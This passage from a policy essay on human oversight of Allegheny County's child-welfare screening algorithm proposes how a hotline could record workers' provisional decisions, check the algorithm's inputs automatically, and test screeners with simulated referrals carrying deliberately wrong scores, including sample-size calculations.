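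Another objection is that the burden of proof is one-sided, because nobody requires an agency to prove that its workers' judgment works without a tool, even though they also make harmful and biased decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues similarly argue for comparing a tool with the human decisions it would influence. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still make other reforms. That is true, but a county may have no better reform ready, in which case delay also does harm.

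People may also value human involvement for reasons other than accuracy. A mother might want someone to hear her explanation even if that person predicts no better than a computer. This is a good reason to keep a person in the process, but it doesn't justify telling her that the person will catch the computer's mistakes.

These objections don't defeat Green's proposal if the proof can come from a limited trial and the comparison is with current practice. The trial would also need to be repeated when the tool changes. The county would have learned little about Version 2 of the AFST from a test of the first version, because Version 2 had different inputs and new defaults.

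### A design for one hotline

A hotline the size of Allegheny's in 2017 would have 34 screeners and supervisors and receive about 11,750 discretionary referrals a year, or 32 a day.

The worker starts with the caller and the county's original records. The records must not come through the scoring software, because a fault in the software could corrupt both the score and the evidence that could show the score is wrong. Before the score appears, the worker enters a provisional decision and the main fact behind it. The system keeps this entry even if the worker later changes the decision, so the county can see what the score changed. If making the entry takes two minutes each time, it adds up to about 390 hours a year, roughly a fifth of a full-time job.

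The score then appears with a list of the inputs that affected it most, each linked to its source record. A worker who sees "previous referrals: 0" can compare it with the three referrals already open on the screen. Some workers may start to rely on the list instead of reading the records first, which is another reason to ask for their provisional decision before showing the list.

Overriding the score should take equal effort in both directions. A worker who wants to investigate a family with a low score should fill in the same form, and need the same approval, as one who wants to close a referral with a high score. If the county thinks missed harm is worse than a needless investigation, it can lower the score at which the tool recommends investigating, which applies that judgment to every family. Requiring extra paperwork for one kind of override makes the result depend partly on each worker's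 willingness to do it.

Workers can make little use of their authority if they don't have time to review cases. The county should let them record when they did only a short review on a busy day, so managers can see when oversight is failing for lack of staff. It should also stop judging workers' performance by their number of overrides, since managers can't tell Ruth from Tom by that number.

Workers should give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the score. If only overrides need a reason, agreement becomes the easy choice, and the county learns nothing about why people agree. The form could offer four answers, with a line for details:

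- The score doesn't match the records.
- The score matches the records, but the records are misleading about this family.
- The score may be right, but the call, the law or an existing service decides the matter.
- The score and the other evidence point the same way, and this is the evidence.

The first answer should go straight to technical staff, who must reply and can tell a software error from one of the tool's known limits. The log should also store the inputs, the model version and exactly what the worker saw. Colorado's law requires organisations to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, and that is a reasonable minimum here too.

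Workers may start writing the same stock reason, such as "family history", on most forms, which would make the log useless. To catch this, a supervisor could read 20 random entries a month and check whether each one includes a fact that appears in the file.

### Checking the inputs automatically

Even careful workers see too few referrals to notice a pattern, so software should look for faults like Allegheny's false zeros. Each night, the system could recalculate the day's scores from the processed records and compare every input with the value it used during the call. Workers legitimately add people and correct details after the score appears. To avoid flagging those changes, the recalculation should use the same list of people and only the records that existed at the time.

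During the fault, only 22% of displayed scores were exactly right. At 32 referrals a day, about 25 scores would have failed the comparison on the first night. Even if later changes to the files explained some of them, so many failures would have been hard to ignore.

A weekly count of flags is a second check that doesn't depend on the recalculation. The developers' test implied about 54 flags in a week of 225 referrals, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 13 by chance. At the rate seen during the fault, there would have been about 19 flags.

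Neither check can find an error that is already in the records. If a mother has two entries in the database and the software misses one, the live and recalculated scores will match and both will be wrong. A worker still has to search for her to find that error.

### Testing the reviewers

The county can test whether workers catch such errors by giving them simulated referrals with scores it knows to be wrong. Suppose an invented family has three earlier referrals in its records. The test designers remove these referrals from the model's inputs but not from the records, and the score falls from 17 to 6. In other cases, the designers should make the score too high, for instance by attaching a stranger's criminal record to the father.

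The test measures whether workers find errors in the score. It can't show whether they predict the future better than the model.

The county should record both whether the worker reports the error and what the worker decides, since a worker can decide a case well without noticing the error. The county can measure the score's effect on decisions by showing some workers the wrong score and others the correct one for the same case.

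Suppose the county would accept a team that reports 60% of wrong scores but not one that reports 40%. For independent cases, the approximate number needed is:

- *n* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.24 for both rates, and *d* is the difference between them, 0.2. The values *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the risks the county accepts of passing a 40% team and of failing a 60% team. If each risk is 5%, both values are 1.645 and *n* is about 65. The team passes if it reports at least 33 of the 65 errors. If the county accepts a 20% risk of failing a 60% team and a 2.5% risk of passing a 40% team, 48 cases are enough.

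Ten cases would be far too few, because a team with a true rate of 40% would have about a one-in-six chance of reporting 60% or more. Comparing two groups, such as workers with and without a list of inputs, takes about 97 wrong-score cases in each group.

These figures need adjusting if each worker handles several cases, because a careful worker will tend to catch most errors and a careless one few. With *m* wrong-score cases per worker and a correlation *ρ* between one worker's results, the number of cases needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If each worker gets three such cases and *ρ* is 0.1, the county needs 78 cases instead of 65. Its 34 staff would provide 102.

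Most of the simulated cases should have correct scores. Otherwise, a worker could do well by objecting to everything, and staff would become more suspicious than they are at work. If one score in ten is wrong, each person handles 30 cases a year, which takes ten hours at 20 minutes per case.

If workers reported 60% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones, the county would get about 61 true reports and 92 false ones. That might be acceptable, because technical staff can check a report quickly, but it would be a serious problem if workers also changed their decisions in the 92 cases where the score was right.

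The test can be used to assess the hotline as a whole but not individuals. Three wrong scores provide almost no information about one person, and giving someone 65 of them in the same mix would take more than 200 hours. Where a supervisor makes the final decision, the supervisor should also review the simulated recommendations, because they may catch an error that the first person missed.

### Simulated calls or live ones?

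The most realistic test would put false scores on real referrals. With 102 such referrals and a 60% catch rate, workers would miss the error for about 41 real families. Some would get the right decision anyway, but others might go through a needless investigation or remain in danger, and none would have agreed to take part. The county can't justify that risk when it has a safer way to test its staff.

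The county could instead have actors call the live hotline with invented reports. The decisions on these calls would put no family at risk, but 102 calls at 45 minutes each would take about 77 hours of staff time, and a real caller might have to wait. Someone would also have to stop each referral before an investigator set out or the invented family entered the county's records. Scheduled simulations away from the live queue avoid these problems.

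Workers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Staff who miss most errors when they expect a test are unlikely to do better during busy routine work. Even if they catch most errors, the county still needs to monitor its live logs for signs that staff check less in practice.

The county also owes its staff some protection. It should tell them that the cases are simulated, warn them about distressing material and count the hours as work. It should build the cases from invented families, since someone could recognise a real family's history even without names. Each worker can see their own results, but managers should see only the totals. Workers who fear punishment for missing an error may treat the simulation as an exam, and the county would then learn even less about how they handle an ordinary call.
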